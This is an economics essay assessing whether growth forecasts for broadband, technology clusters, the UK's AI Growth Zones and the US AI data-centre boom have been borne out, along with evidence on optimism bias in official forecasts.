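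Including the value to consumers roughly doubles the measured benefits of Britain's broadband programme. That value is uncertain because it is estimated from house prices, which rose by £1,700 to £3,500 on average in areas that got the upgrade. Buyers may have paid partly for better jobs nearby, in which case the evaluation counts some of the productivity gain twice.

The pandemic strengthened the defenders' case. In April 2020 almost half of British workers did some of their work at home, which many of them could not have done over dial-up. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis (2021) estimated from surveys that giving every American a fast, reliable home connection would raise labour productivity by 1.1 percent, and that the gain would be nearly three times as large in a disaster like the pandemic. Their estimate relies on workers' own judgement of how much more they would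 get done, so it is closer to a forecast than a measurement. Some of this benefit does show up in GDP, since output in 2020 would have fallen further if office staff had been unable to work. The value of a subsidy programme also depends on how much its upgrade added to the basic broadband most people already had, and video calls need only a few megabits per second.

These benefits are a good reason to have built the networks. They don't make the growth forecasts more accurate, because SQW deliberately excluded consumer surplus from its projection of £20 per £1. They also don't bring in tax revenue as growth does. A family that values its connection at £20 a month more than it pays is better off, but the treasury collects no tax on the difference. The same will be true of much of the benefit people get from free AI chatbots.

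## Did policies to build technology clusters deliver the growth expected of them?

Governments have also tried to raise growth by creating technology clusters, which are groups of related firms and institutions located close together, such as the chip and software companies of Silicon Valley. Economists have good evidence that firms in clusters are slightly more productive, but much less evidence that governments can create clusters. The programmes they have evaluated brought gains that were small, mixed or too uncertain to detect.

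### Why firms gather, and why subsidies may not help

A large cluster can support specialised suppliers that no single firm could keep in business. Employers there find workers with unusual skills more easily, and people pick up ideas from others in the same trade. The economist Alfred Marshall described these benefits in the nineteenth century. A hundred years later, the business scholar Michael Porter persuaded many governments to pursue them.

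Clusters also have costs, because firms and workers compete for the same land. Duranton (2011), in *California Dreamin’*, weighs these costs against the benefits. As a cluster grows, productivity at first rises faster than rents, but rents later catch up. Firms and workers keep arriving until they are no better off there than elsewhere. If a government then makes the cluster more productive without limiting its size, more of them arrive and costs rise until the advantage is gone. Landowners may keep much of the gain. This result assumes that people move freely. Where they don't, local workers keep more of the gain.

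Cluster policies most often fail at an earlier step, when the cluster doesn't form. Firms in Silicon Valley are productive partly because talented people and promising companies chose to go there, and a subsidised business park doesn't come with those people. Frederick Terman, the Stanford dean who helped create Silicon Valley, later tried to do the same in New Jersey and failed. Duranton cites a survey of more than 700 clusters that found only one case of a government creating a cluster from nothing, at Hsinchu in Taiwan. This suggests that governments rarely start clusters, though it doesn't give a success rate, because the survey covered clusters rather than attempts to build them. Porter himself advised governments to support only clusters that had already shown some commercial success.

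### How large the gains are

Economists measure the benefit as an elasticity. An elasticity of 0.04 means that productivity is 0.04 percent higher for each 1 percent increase in an area's specialisation, which is roughly the industry's share of local jobs. Most estimates lie between 0.02 and 0.10, with a midpoint of 0.04 or 0.05. Duranton rounds the typical gain from doubling specialisation to about 4 percent, though the exact figure is nearer 3 percent:

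2^0.04 ≈ 1.028

Even this is probably too high, because the best workers tend to move to the biggest clusters. When Duranton and two colleagues followed French workers over time and controlled for their skills, the elasticity for wages fell by half, from 0.043 to 0.021. The table shows what these numbers imply.

| Elasticity | Gain from doubling specialisation | Increase in specialisation needed for a 10 percent gain |
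|---|---|---|
| 0.021 (French wages, controlling for skills) | 1.5% | 94 times |
| 0.043 (French wages, before that control) | 3.0% | 9 times |
| 0.08 (an industry that gains a lot from clustering) | 5.7% | 3.3 times |

The first row is impossible for any industry that already employs more than about 1 percent of local workers. The national effect would be smaller still. Suppose technology firms produce 5 percent of GDP and a government doubles the specialisation of every technology cluster in the country. At an elasticity of 0.043, GDP would see a one-time gain of about 0.15 percent, less than the OBR expects AI to add in 2030 alone.

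Duranton also finds little support for the claim that specialised clusters produce more innovation. One leading study found that local specialisation reduced innovation and a varied mix of industries increased it. He recommends that local governments concentrate on transport, planning and public services, which they understand better than biotechnology. The institution that paid for his paper disagreed so strongly with its conclusions that it asked to remain anonymous.

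These estimates could understate the benefits of the most important clusters. They measure how much better firms do in existing industries, but a cluster like Silicon Valley also creates new products that people use all over the world, and local wages don't capture that benefit. A government that wants to claim this benefit for its own programme has to show that the programme is likely to produce the next Silicon Valley, and deliberate attempts to do so have a poor record.

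### France supports the strugglers

In 1998 the French agency for regional policy invited groups of neighbouring firms in the same industry to bid for money for joint projects, such as a common brand or an export campaign. It funded about 100 of these "local productive systems" in 1999 and 2000. The government hoped to copy Italy's industrial districts, where small firms had learned to cooperate without official help.

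Martin, Mayer and Mayneris (2010), in *Public support to clusters*, compared 483 supported manufacturing firms with unsupported ones between 1996 and 2004. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after the policy began. For example, if supported firms improve by 5 percent and similar unsupported firms by 3 percent, the estimated effect of the policy is 2 percentage points.

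The agency had mostly chosen firms in declining industries and regions. These firms produced about €40,000 of value added per worker, compared with €43,000 at other firms, and already received more public subsidies than average. Duranton cites a relative fall of about 5 percent in the supported firms' TFP. Martin and colleagues put the fall at about 2 percent when they compared each firm with its own past. The policy probably did not cause even that smaller fall, because the firms had been falling behind before they joined. After adjusting for the earlier decline, the researchers found either no clear effect or a slight improvement that was barely significant and did not last. They found no reliable effect on jobs or exports.

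The average grant was only €37,500 for a whole group of firms, too little to be expected to transform an industry. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger programmes, such as the €1.5 billion that France committed to "competitiveness clusters" for 2006 to 2008. How the agency chose firms is more informative. It announced a policy to build on strength but, as governments often do, sent the money to places that needed help. A forecaster who assumed that the most promising firms would get the grants would have been wrong.

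### Bavaria gets more innovators

Bavaria's cluster policy, introduced in 1999, had better results. It encouraged firms in selected industries to work with each other and with public research institutes. Falck, Heblich and Kipar (2010), in *Industrial innovation*, added a comparison to the French method by checking whether the gap between targeted and other industries changed more in Bavaria than elsewhere in Germany. This removes the effect of anything that helped all Bavarian firms or the same industries across the country.

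The policy made firms in the targeted industries 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to innovate. They also cut their research spending by an average of 19.4 percent, cooperated more with public institutes and found it easier to hire researchers. They may have innovated more cheaply by sharing knowledge, which would be a gain in efficiency. They may also have let public institutes do work that they used to pay for themselves, in which case taxpayers bore part of the cost.

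An earlier version of the research, *The extension of clusters* (2008), found that large firms accounted for most of the extra innovation. Neither version shows how much output the innovations added. A firm counts as an innovator regardless of how many units its new product sells, so the extra innovation in Bavaria can't be converted into a growth rate.

### London's Tech City, two years late

Prime Minister David Cameron launched the Tech City programme in November 2010 to speed up the growth of about 2,800 technology companies around Old Street in east London. The government advertised the area, helped selected firms, and set up an agency to bring companies and investors together. Supporters point to the growth in venture capital deals for technology companies across London, from £384 million in 2013 to £1.8 billion in 2018.

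The cluster was already growing before the programme began, so *Does Light Touch Cluster Policy Work?* (Nathan, 2019) estimates how it would have developed without the programme. The paper compares the cluster with other parts of London, including a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of neighbourhoods chosen to match the area's earlier path. By this measure, the number of digital technology workplaces, mainly in hardware and software, rose by 27 percent and employment in them by 44 percent, or 1,167 jobs.

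The effect on productivity was mixed. Revenue per worker rose by 13.9 percent at digital content firms, such as advertising and design companies, which were larger and better established. At digital technology firms it fell slightly at first and was consistently higher only after 2015. This fits Duranton's theory, because newer firms faced higher rents and more competition before they gained much from their neighbours. Revenue per worker is a rough measure of productivity, since it falls when competition forces firms to cut prices, even if their output is unchanged.

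Timing is a bigger problem for the programme, because Nathan found that most of the effects appeared before the policy could have caused them. They began around 2008, when journalists started writing about "Silicon Roundabout", and the yearly changes in 2008–10 were larger than any in 2011–17. The programme was also meant to attract foreign investment, but British-owned firms drove the growth in new arrivals. In a summary for the LSE, Nathan argues that this kind of inexpensive support may work for an established cluster but is less likely to create a new one.

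### Jobs that only moved

Most of the firms that moved to Tech City came from elsewhere in London. Economists call this displacement, meaning that a policy attracts activity to one place at the expense of another. They also ask how much of the activity would not have happened without the policy, which they call additionality.

Suppose a government announces that a new technology zone has created 1,000 jobs. If 700 of them moved from elsewhere in the country, the zone has added at most 300 nationally. If another 100 were at a company that had already decided to build there, the policy added at most 200.

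Even the 200 overstate the gain if most of the people who took them left other jobs. If they produced £60,000 a year before and now produce £80,000, national output rises by £4 million:

200 × (£80,000 − £60,000) = £4 million

If a press release credited the zone with all the output of its 1,000 workers, the reported gain would be £80 million. The actual gain could be larger than £4 million if the zone hired people who would otherwise have been unemployed, or if the 700 who moved became more productive there. But the clusters those workers left would lose some of the same benefits.

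Displacement can also make an evaluation overstate a policy's effect. When a firm moves from a comparison neighbourhood into the zone, the zone gains the firm's jobs and the comparison neighbourhood loses them.

Officials can worsen the additionality problem by how they choose sites. America's Opportunity Zones programme gives tax breaks for investment in designated areas. *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2026) found that state governors favoured places where developers were already planning construction. A governor who does this can expect high investment in the zones, but much of it would have happened without the tax break.

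Few cluster programmes promised to raise national GDP, so they are hard to judge as growth forecasts. The French programme aimed for more competitive firms, the Bavarian one for more innovation, and the British one for a larger cluster with more foreign investment. Their records still help test one assumption behind bigger forecasts, that investment attracted to one place adds to the national total.

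### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British government is now making similar promises about AI. It announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025 as part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and has designated five: in Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. These are areas where it wants companies to build data centres quickly. The full programme appears in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). The department plans to:

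- give the zones priority for electricity connections, which along with its other measures could save up to five years
- cut electricity costs for data centres in areas where they help the grid, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland
- speed up planning decisions
- spend up to an initial £5 million per zone on local AI adoption, research and start-ups.

English councils will also keep all the growth in business property taxes from their zones for 25 years. The department expects these measures to attract up to £100 billion of extra investment and create more than 10,000 jobs.

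Much of this has little to do with cluster theory. A data centre employs few people, so it can't create much of a shared labour market, and a company in Bristol can rent computing power from Lanarkshire without moving there. The zones could still succeed at their main aim of building computing capacity sooner, but the claims about local prosperity depend on suppliers, skilled workers and start-ups gathering around the buildings.

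Ministers have since raised the jobs figure. A junior minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government expected more than 15,000 jobs, including construction, permanent and supplier jobs, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). The same month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that the five zones were "creating 15,000 jobs and unlocking £40 billion of investment", according to Westminster Brief. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* puts the government's January total at £28.2 billion of prospective investment, and notes that such figures are mostly commitments and forecasts.

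The evidence for the job claims is weak. Foxglove, a campaign group, used freedom-of-information requests to trace two of them. The government said a zone in Northumberland would create 4,000 jobs, a figure it got from the county council, which got it from QTS, the company seeking permission to build the data centre. Officials then scaled up from the same project to claim 5,000 jobs in South Wales. If the national total includes both figures, more than half of it rests on one developer's estimate.

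Most of these jobs may also be temporary or elsewhere. Plans for a £10 billion campus in Northumberland include 400 full-time jobs on the site, or £25 million of investment for each one. The pattern is similar in the United States, where some data centres employ fewer than a tenth as many people as it took to build them (Skinner, 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*). When asked to split the British total into construction, permanent and indirect jobs, the government replied that it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs would be or where.

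The investment figures have similar problems. The government said the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption learned this was an estimate of the investment needed to use all the site's electricity, and that no company had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone.

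Data centres can raise local employment. In a May 2026 draft of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, which covered about 770 American facilities, Bahar and Wright found that private employment in a county rose by 4 to 5 percent after a data centre arrived. They have since revised their results, according to an editor's note on *New evidence on data center employment effects*. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, which uses historical cable routes to separate cause from effect, also finds gains in local employment and payrolls. Neither study supports a claim about national employment, because a county can gain workers that its neighbours lose.

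Even if all 15,000 British jobs were permanent and additional, and each worker produced £100,000 a year, they would add £1.5 billion to annual output, or about 0.05 percent of GDP. Data centres can add more than this because much of their output comes from equipment rather than labour. But a national productivity boom would have to come from other firms using the computing power, and those firms could be anywhere.

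It is too early to say whether the zones work. The electricity discounts and new tax rules are not due to start until April 2027. South Wales has its first customer for AI computing capacity, and an existing data centre in Lanarkshire is expanding with a £300 million financing package. But Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports little evidence that zone status has sped up development. North Tyneside approved ten relevant applications in 2025, up from four in 2024, but many were under way before it became part of a zone.

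The department wrote in its delivery plan that it would judge the zones by the growth, skills and opportunities they create, as well as by what gets built. The plan schedules a 2030 review of the electricity discount but contains no method for evaluating the programme. In November 2026 the growth minister, Dan Tomlinson, added a condition that new data centres must bring local benefits and have the community's consent, according to International Business Times' *UK Minister Backs Data Center Expansion Despite Growing International Backlash* (2026).

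The government could still measure those benefits properly if it started now. It would need to record which projects had permission or funding before each zone began, and count permanent jobs separately from construction jobs. It could then compare the zones with places that applied but were turned down or had to wait. These might include the East Midlands, whose bid ministers were still considering in March 2026. The comparison should also include surrounding areas, because research on earlier enterprise zones, which offered firms tax breaks and simpler planning, found mixed benefits for local residents and little sign of gains in neighbouring areas.

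## Are official growth forecasts too optimistic as a rule, and why?

Economists who compare official growth forecasts with actual growth usually find that the forecasts were too high, and that the gap was larger for forecasts made further ahead. Political pressure explains only part of this. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is independent, yet for more than a decade it kept forecasting a recovery in productivity that didn't happen. American forecasts have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

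### How to test a forecaster

In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz described a test that is still standard. Take a forecaster's past forecasts, plot each one against the outcome, and fit a straight line through the points:

outcome = a + b × forecast

For a good forecaster, a is 0 and b is 1, so growth averages 2 percent after forecasts of 2 percent and 4 percent after forecasts of 4 percent. Two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, fail the test in different ways:

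| Forecast | Growth after Anna's forecast | Growth after Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.75% |
| 2% | 1% | 2.25% |
| 3% | 2% | 2.75% |
| 4% | 3% | 3.25% |
| Fitted line | a = −1, b = 1 | a = 1.25, b = 0.5 |

Suppose one forecaster, Anna, is always one percentage point too optimistic about growth. Another, Ben, has an average error of zero, but he exaggerates. When he predicts a boom, growth is only a little faster than usual, and when he predicts a slump, it is only a little slower. Checking only the average error would reveal Anna's optimism but not Ben's exaggeration.

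Real outcomes scatter around the line, so researchers test whether a and b differ from 0 and 1 by more than chance would explain. This is hard to do for long-range forecasts because few of them cover periods that don't overlap. Researchers also can't estimate b if a forecaster publishes nearly the same figure every year.

A forecaster can overpredict growth on average without being too optimistic. The OBR explains in its June 2026 evaluation that its central forecast assumes no new shocks to the economy, and it observes that negative shocks tend to be larger than positive ones. For example, a forecaster might predict growth of 1.5 percent every year for ten years, when growth is actually 1.7 percent in five of those years, 1.3 percent in four, and −5 percent in one. The forecast was too low as often as it was too high, which is what the OBR aims for, but it was 0.6 percentage points too high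 on average. Most studies of official forecasts report average errors, so some of the optimism they find may come from occasional large downturns.

### Thirty-three countries

The broadest evidence on national governments comes from the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, forecasts of annual GDP growth were too high by:

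- 0.4 pp one year ahead
- 1.1 pp two years ahead
- 1.8 pp three years ahead.

Errors in both directions should be larger for forecasts that look further ahead, because the distant future is harder to predict. That doesn't explain why these forecasts are also more overoptimistic on average. Frankel argues that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking.

The forecasts were also further above actual growth when they were made in booms. For every 1 percent that GDP was above its long-run trend, the three-year-ahead growth forecast was too high by a further 0.7 percentage points. Governments seem to have expected good times to continue. They were too optimistic in slumps as well, when they expected a quick recovery. Frankel found no clear bias in growth forecasts made when GDP was close to its trend.

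These results depend heavily on the financial crisis. Many of the European countries have three-year forecasts only for 2001–2009. If a government forecast 2 percent growth for each year from 2003 to 2009 and was exactly right until output fell by 4.5 percent in 2009, its average error would be 0.9 percentage points. The crisis could also exaggerate the boom effect. If the trend line is fitted to data that include the crash, the line is lower, and the years before the crash look more like a boom than they did at the time.

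Not every country's forecasts were too optimistic. Chile's growth forecasts were 0.8 percentage points too low one year ahead, and South Africa's were only 0.2 points too high, compared with 1.7 points in Mexico. Official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

International institutions have also made overly optimistic forecasts. Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro, in *Growth: Now and Forever?* (2014), studied the long-range forecasts that IMF and World Bank staff use to judge whether countries can repay their debts. The staff often expected countries that had recently grown fast to keep doing so, although global experience suggests that fast growth usually fades. Ho and Mauro also found that the IMF's main forecasts are more optimistic for years further ahead. IMF economists don't face elections, but a forecast of fast growth can make a loan easier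 to justify.

Over-optimistic forecasts can harm an economy. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2018), Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems found that countries with over-optimistic IMF forecasts were more likely to have recessions and debt problems a few years later. The optimism might not have caused these problems, since the forecasts could have missed trouble that was already coming. To test this, Beaudry and Willems used the rotation between countries of the IMF officials who lead its country teams, some of whom are habitually more optimistic than others. Optimism still seemed to lead to worse outcomes, apparently because governments, firms and households borrowed more.

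### CBO and the White House

CBO's five-year forecasts of output growth have been 0.2 pp too high on average, as described earlier. That isn't good evidence of bias. The typical error was 1.1 pp, and CBO's record contains only about eight five-year periods that don't overlap, so chance alone could easily produce an average error of 0.4 pp in either direction:

1.1 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.4

The White House has a more mixed record. Earlier studies that Frankel reviews found little bias in government forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s, but too much optimism in some long-range growth forecasts made up to 1994. Alan Auerbach found that the White House overestimated tax revenue between 1986 and 1993 and then underestimated it until 1999. John Frendreis and Raymond Tatalovich found in 2000 that the White House forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than CBO and the Federal Reserve did.

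White House forecasts are sometimes less optimistic than CBO's. In the January projections for 1999 to 2004 shown earlier, the White House expected slower productivity growth than CBO every time. Frankel's most prominent example of official over-optimism is the White House's 2001 claim that budget surpluses would total nearly $5 trillion over ten years. But CBO had projected $5.6 trillion that January, so the White House's politics can't explain the whole error.

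The gap has been much wider under President Trump. His first budget projected growth of 3 percent a year. Growth came close to that in 2018 but slowed again in 2019, before the pandemic. The later projection of about 4 percent has also been far too high so far. The White House assumes that Congress will pass the president's plans, so its forecasts can be wrong even if it judged the effects of those plans correctly.

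### The OBR's long wait for a recovery

British productivity grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5 percent a year in the decade after it, according to *Trend setters*, a paper from the Resolution Foundation think tank (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025). The OBR, created in 2010, kept forecasting that growth would recover most of the way to its old rate. Each time, growth stayed low and the OBR moved the predicted recovery further into the future.

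The OBR has lowered its medium-term assumption in steps:

- In March 2016 it made a cut after years of weak data. It noted that productivity had disappointed in many other advanced economies too, according to OBR's *Productivity*, a collection of summaries.
- In November 2017 it made its largest cut. Christensen and Thwaites put this at 0.6 pp, comparing the final years of two forecasts, while OBR gives it as 0.5 pp.
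- In March 2020 it took off another 0.1 pp, partly because of Brexit.
- In November 2025 it cut the assumption from 1.3 to 1.0 percent.

The OBR acknowledged in March 2025 that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. There is no sign that ministers caused this. The OBR's three members state in each recent forecast that nobody pressured them to change their conclusions. A forecaster might still hesitate to cut a growth forecast if the cut would force the government to raise taxes, even if nobody asked for a delay, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

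Christensen and Thwaites note that by early 2025 the OBR's assumption was also much higher than those of most other forecasters, including the Bank of England. In the United States in the 1990s, by contrast, official and private forecasters made the same errors.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has since changed how it counts hours worked. It now estimates that output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year between 2009 and 2019, up from 0.7 percent (Taylor 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*). The OBR originally assumed about 2.2 percent, so the revision reduces its overestimate from 1.5 to 0.9 percentage points.

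The new figures make the OBR's later forecasts look much better. The learning rule that Edge and colleagues tested on American forecasts, which moves the estimate by 11.5 percent of each year's surprise, shows how much. Start the rule at 2.2 percent in 2010 and feed it the average growth rate for 2010 to 2024:

| Data | Average growth, 2010–2024 | Rule's estimate after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Old ONS method | 0.4% | 0.7% |
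| New ONS method | 1.0% | 1.2% |

In March 2025 the OBR assumed growth of about 1.3 percent. Even a forecaster who learned slowly from the old data would have expected much lower growth. The rule gives almost exactly the OBR's figure when applied to the new data. The weight in the rule comes from American data, so it is only a rough guide to Britain.

The revision doesn't show that the OBR's forecasts for the public finances were right. Tax receipts depend more on output per worker than on output per hour, and the ONS raised its estimate of growth in output per worker only from 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year. People produced more per hour than the old figures showed, but they also worked fewer hours.

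Some economists warned in 2025 against the OBR's expected cut to its productivity forecast. *Navigating in the fog*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, argued that a cut would be premature and could lead to damaging tax rises or spending cuts. Analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, called it "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever, according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*. The OBR made the cut, and Taylor reports that output per hour then grew by 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. One strong year is weak evidence about the trend, as the American data for 2002 and 2003 showed. But CBO also lowered its productivity forecast in 1997, just as growth was picking up.

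### Why forecasts come out too high

Governments have a reason to prefer high growth forecasts, which let them promise lower deficits without raising taxes or cutting spending. Frankel tested this with euro countries, which are subject to a deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP. A government close to the limit can meet it on paper by forecasting faster growth. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a later paper that builds on this research, most euro countries with deficits above the limit forecast every year until the 2010 crisis that they would get below it.

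Frankel concludes that the rule made growth forecasts more optimistic during booms, but his results support such an effect better for budget forecasts than for growth forecasts. The table shows how much the forecast error grew for each 1 percent that GDP was above trend. Budget errors are in percent of GDP.

| Forecast | Horizon | All countries | Countries under the euro rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | Two years | 0.26 | 0.51 |
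| Budget balance | Three years | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| GDP growth | Two years | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GDP growth | Three years | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The effect on budget forecasts was nearly twice as large under the rule, but the effect on growth forecasts was about the same or smaller. Countries that joined the euro also had over-optimistic growth forecasts in the five years before they joined, when Frankel thinks they had no reason to exaggerate. Political incentives can even encourage pessimism. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps because its government had promised to balance the budget and didn't want to risk missing that target.

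A government can also make an independent forecast too optimistic without interfering in it, by not following its own stated plans. The OBR has to base its forecasts on those plans. It reports that since March 2022 it has repeatedly forecast that borrowing would fall by about half a percent of GDP a year, but borrowing stayed near 5 percent of GDP for four years. Energy prices and weak growth were partly to blame, but successive governments also postponed the tax rises or spending cuts they had planned.

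Reliance on an old average explains more of the OBR's record. Its medium-term assumption was roughly halfway between the growth rates before and after the financial crisis:

(2.2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.4 percent

That was a reasonable guess when the slowdown was a few years old and might have been temporary. It became less reasonable every year that growth stayed low, but the formula gave the earlier decade the same weight. Christensen and Thwaites show that giving the later decade a weight of 70 percent lowers the result to 1.0 percent. The choice of years before the crisis matters much less. Martin (2026) used 1976 to 2006 and estimated a trend of 1.9 to 2.1 percent, which would lower the halfway figure by about 0.1 percentage points.

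Figures for a single technology can also be too high because people quote the highest estimates. Suppose AI will add 0.3 pp a year to growth, and ten economists produce unbiased estimates of the effect with a standard deviation of 0.2 pp. If a minister always quotes the highest of the ten, the quoted figure will average about 0.6 pp, twice the true effect. Something like this happened with broadband, when campaigners and governments repeated the World Bank's unusually large estimate for years. Budget offices are less prone to this because they have to choose a central estimate and explain it.

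Commissioned research may add to the problem, but the evidence from growth forecasts is limited. Verizon supported the study behind the $500 billion broadband claim, and the British government paid for the forecast of £20 for every £1. But the World Bank, which doesn't sell broadband, also published an estimate that was probably far too high. The evidence is better in medicine, which has thousands of comparable studies. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27 percent more likely to report favourable results when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Funders can also choose what to publicise. The institution that paid for Duranton's sceptical paper on clusters didn't want to be named on it.

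In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and passenger numbers were on average only about half of what planners had predicted. Road forecasts were often badly wrong too, but traffic was on average slightly higher than predicted. People who plan projects tend to be too optimistic even about their own work, but optimism alone should have made the road forecasts too high as well. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters of rail projects often exaggerate demand deliberately to win funding.

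The British Treasury has tried to correct for this since 2003 by telling officials to add a standard percentage to a project's estimated cost and to reduce that percentage only as they deal with the risks. The percentage starts at 24 percent for an ordinary building, 66 percent for unusual civil engineering, and 200 percent for equipment and development projects, which include new IT systems. These figures come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's review of about 50 large public projects.

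These adjustments do little to correct growth forecasts, because the standard figures cover costs and delays rather than benefits. The guidance warns that benefits may also fall short, but it has no standard percentage for them and suggests testing how far they could fall before the project stops being worthwhile. The broadband programme, for example, cost the public less than expected, but on comparable terms it returned only about a quarter of what the consultants had forecast.

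### Are forecasts for new technology always too high?

The forecasts for IT and broadband were wrong in different ways. The table lists those with results clear enough to score, along with the European growth target set in 2000, which relied partly on the spread of IT.

| Forecast | What was forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, 1997 | US productivity growth | Too low by about 1.3 pp a year |
| CBO, 2001 | US productivity growth | Too high by about 0.3 pp a year |
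| CBO, 2004 | US productivity growth | Too high by about 0.7 pp a year |
| EU leaders, 2000 | EU growth after reforms | Too high by more than 1.5 pp a year |
| Crandall and Jackson, 2001 | Value of US broadband | At least 15 times too high at 50 percent adoption, on a narrower measure |
| Australia's network company, 2010 | Return on the broadband network | Company later cut its estimate from 7 to about 3 percent |
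| SQW, 2013 | Return on UK broadband subsidies | About four times too high over ten years |

Six of the seven forecasts were too high. If errors in either direction were equally likely, six or more would be too high about 6 percent of the time. The evidence of optimism bias is weaker than that figure implies, because the forecasts aren't independent. The three CBO forecasts cover overlapping years, and the financial crisis affected several of the results.

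CBO's three forecasts were about 0.1 pp too low on average, so they were not too optimistic overall. But they do badly on the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, with a fitted slope of about −0.2 instead of 1, so higher forecasts were not followed by faster growth. Three points can't establish a slope, but the pattern fits a forecaster who relies on recent growth rather than one who is always too optimistic.

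The other four forecasts were all too high, and the people who published or paid for each one wanted to build or promote something. We can't use technology clusters to determine whether official forecasts are usually too optimistic, because few cluster programmes came with a growth forecast that could be checked against results.

Promoted technologies may also be a biased sample, because governments and companies publish large estimates for technologies that already have powerful supporters. Nobody had an official estimate in 1990 of what the web would add to GDP. Such an estimate might well have been too low, but the table can't include a forecast that nobody made. The sample may also leave out forgotten failures. In the 1980s the Japanese government funded a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that could reason, and it had little commercial effect.

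The large estimates of AI's potential resemble the broadband forecasts because governments and consultancies use them to win support for investment. The 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points that budget offices include for AI are more like CBO's productivity projections, which were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

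## Does the evidence to the end of 2026 bear the AI forecasts out?

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but economists can't yet separate AI's contribution from other causes. AI's clearest effect so far is on spending, as companies build data centres on a huge scale. This raises demand and GDP now, whether or not the data centres make anyone more productive. Most AI growth forecasts concern the productivity gains from using the technology, so a year of strong growth driven by construction doesn't confirm them.

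### What the data-centre boom adds to GDP

American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP.

Most of the extra spending did not raise American output, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Statisticians add up all spending and then subtract imports:

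GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan and pays American builders $20 million to house them, investment rises by $120 million, imports rise by $100 million, and GDP rises by only $20 million. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and much of the server assembly is also done abroad. American spending on computers grew at an annual rate of 104 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but its net contribution to GDP was much smaller than that rate suggests.

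Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports. The share is about 90 percent for computers but only 10 percent for construction. That leaves:

1.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP

He then simulated the boom in FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. In the model, people who earn money from the build-out spend some of it, but interest rates also rise, which discourages other investment. In the simulation, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the build-out. Adding the stock-market gains that came with the boom, which make shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raised the figure to 0.6 percent.

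The import share is uncertain. Federal Reserve staff put it at about half, according to 金融界's Chinese-language news report *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). A share of half would double the direct contribution to 0.65 percent of GDP, using Furman's spending figure. But Furman thinks the share could be higher than 75 percent.

The build-out started in mid-2024, so a gain of 0.3 percent works out at a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. That is about the same as CBO's allowance for AI, but it won't last in the same way. Spending has to keep rising to keep adding to growth, whereas a firm that has learned to produce more with the same staff keeps that gain even if it stops buying computers. If spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, where Furman expects it to be by the end of 2026, the gain settles at about 0.45 percent of GDP by the end of 2028. If the boom ends and the stock-market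 gains disappear, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

Other investment has also weakened during the boom. Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes data-centre spending as pushing interest rates up and lower housing investment as partly offsetting this.

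### How fast productivity is growing

Output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The table compares this with earlier periods, using figures from the Bureau (2026) and from a paper by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a think tank.

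| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
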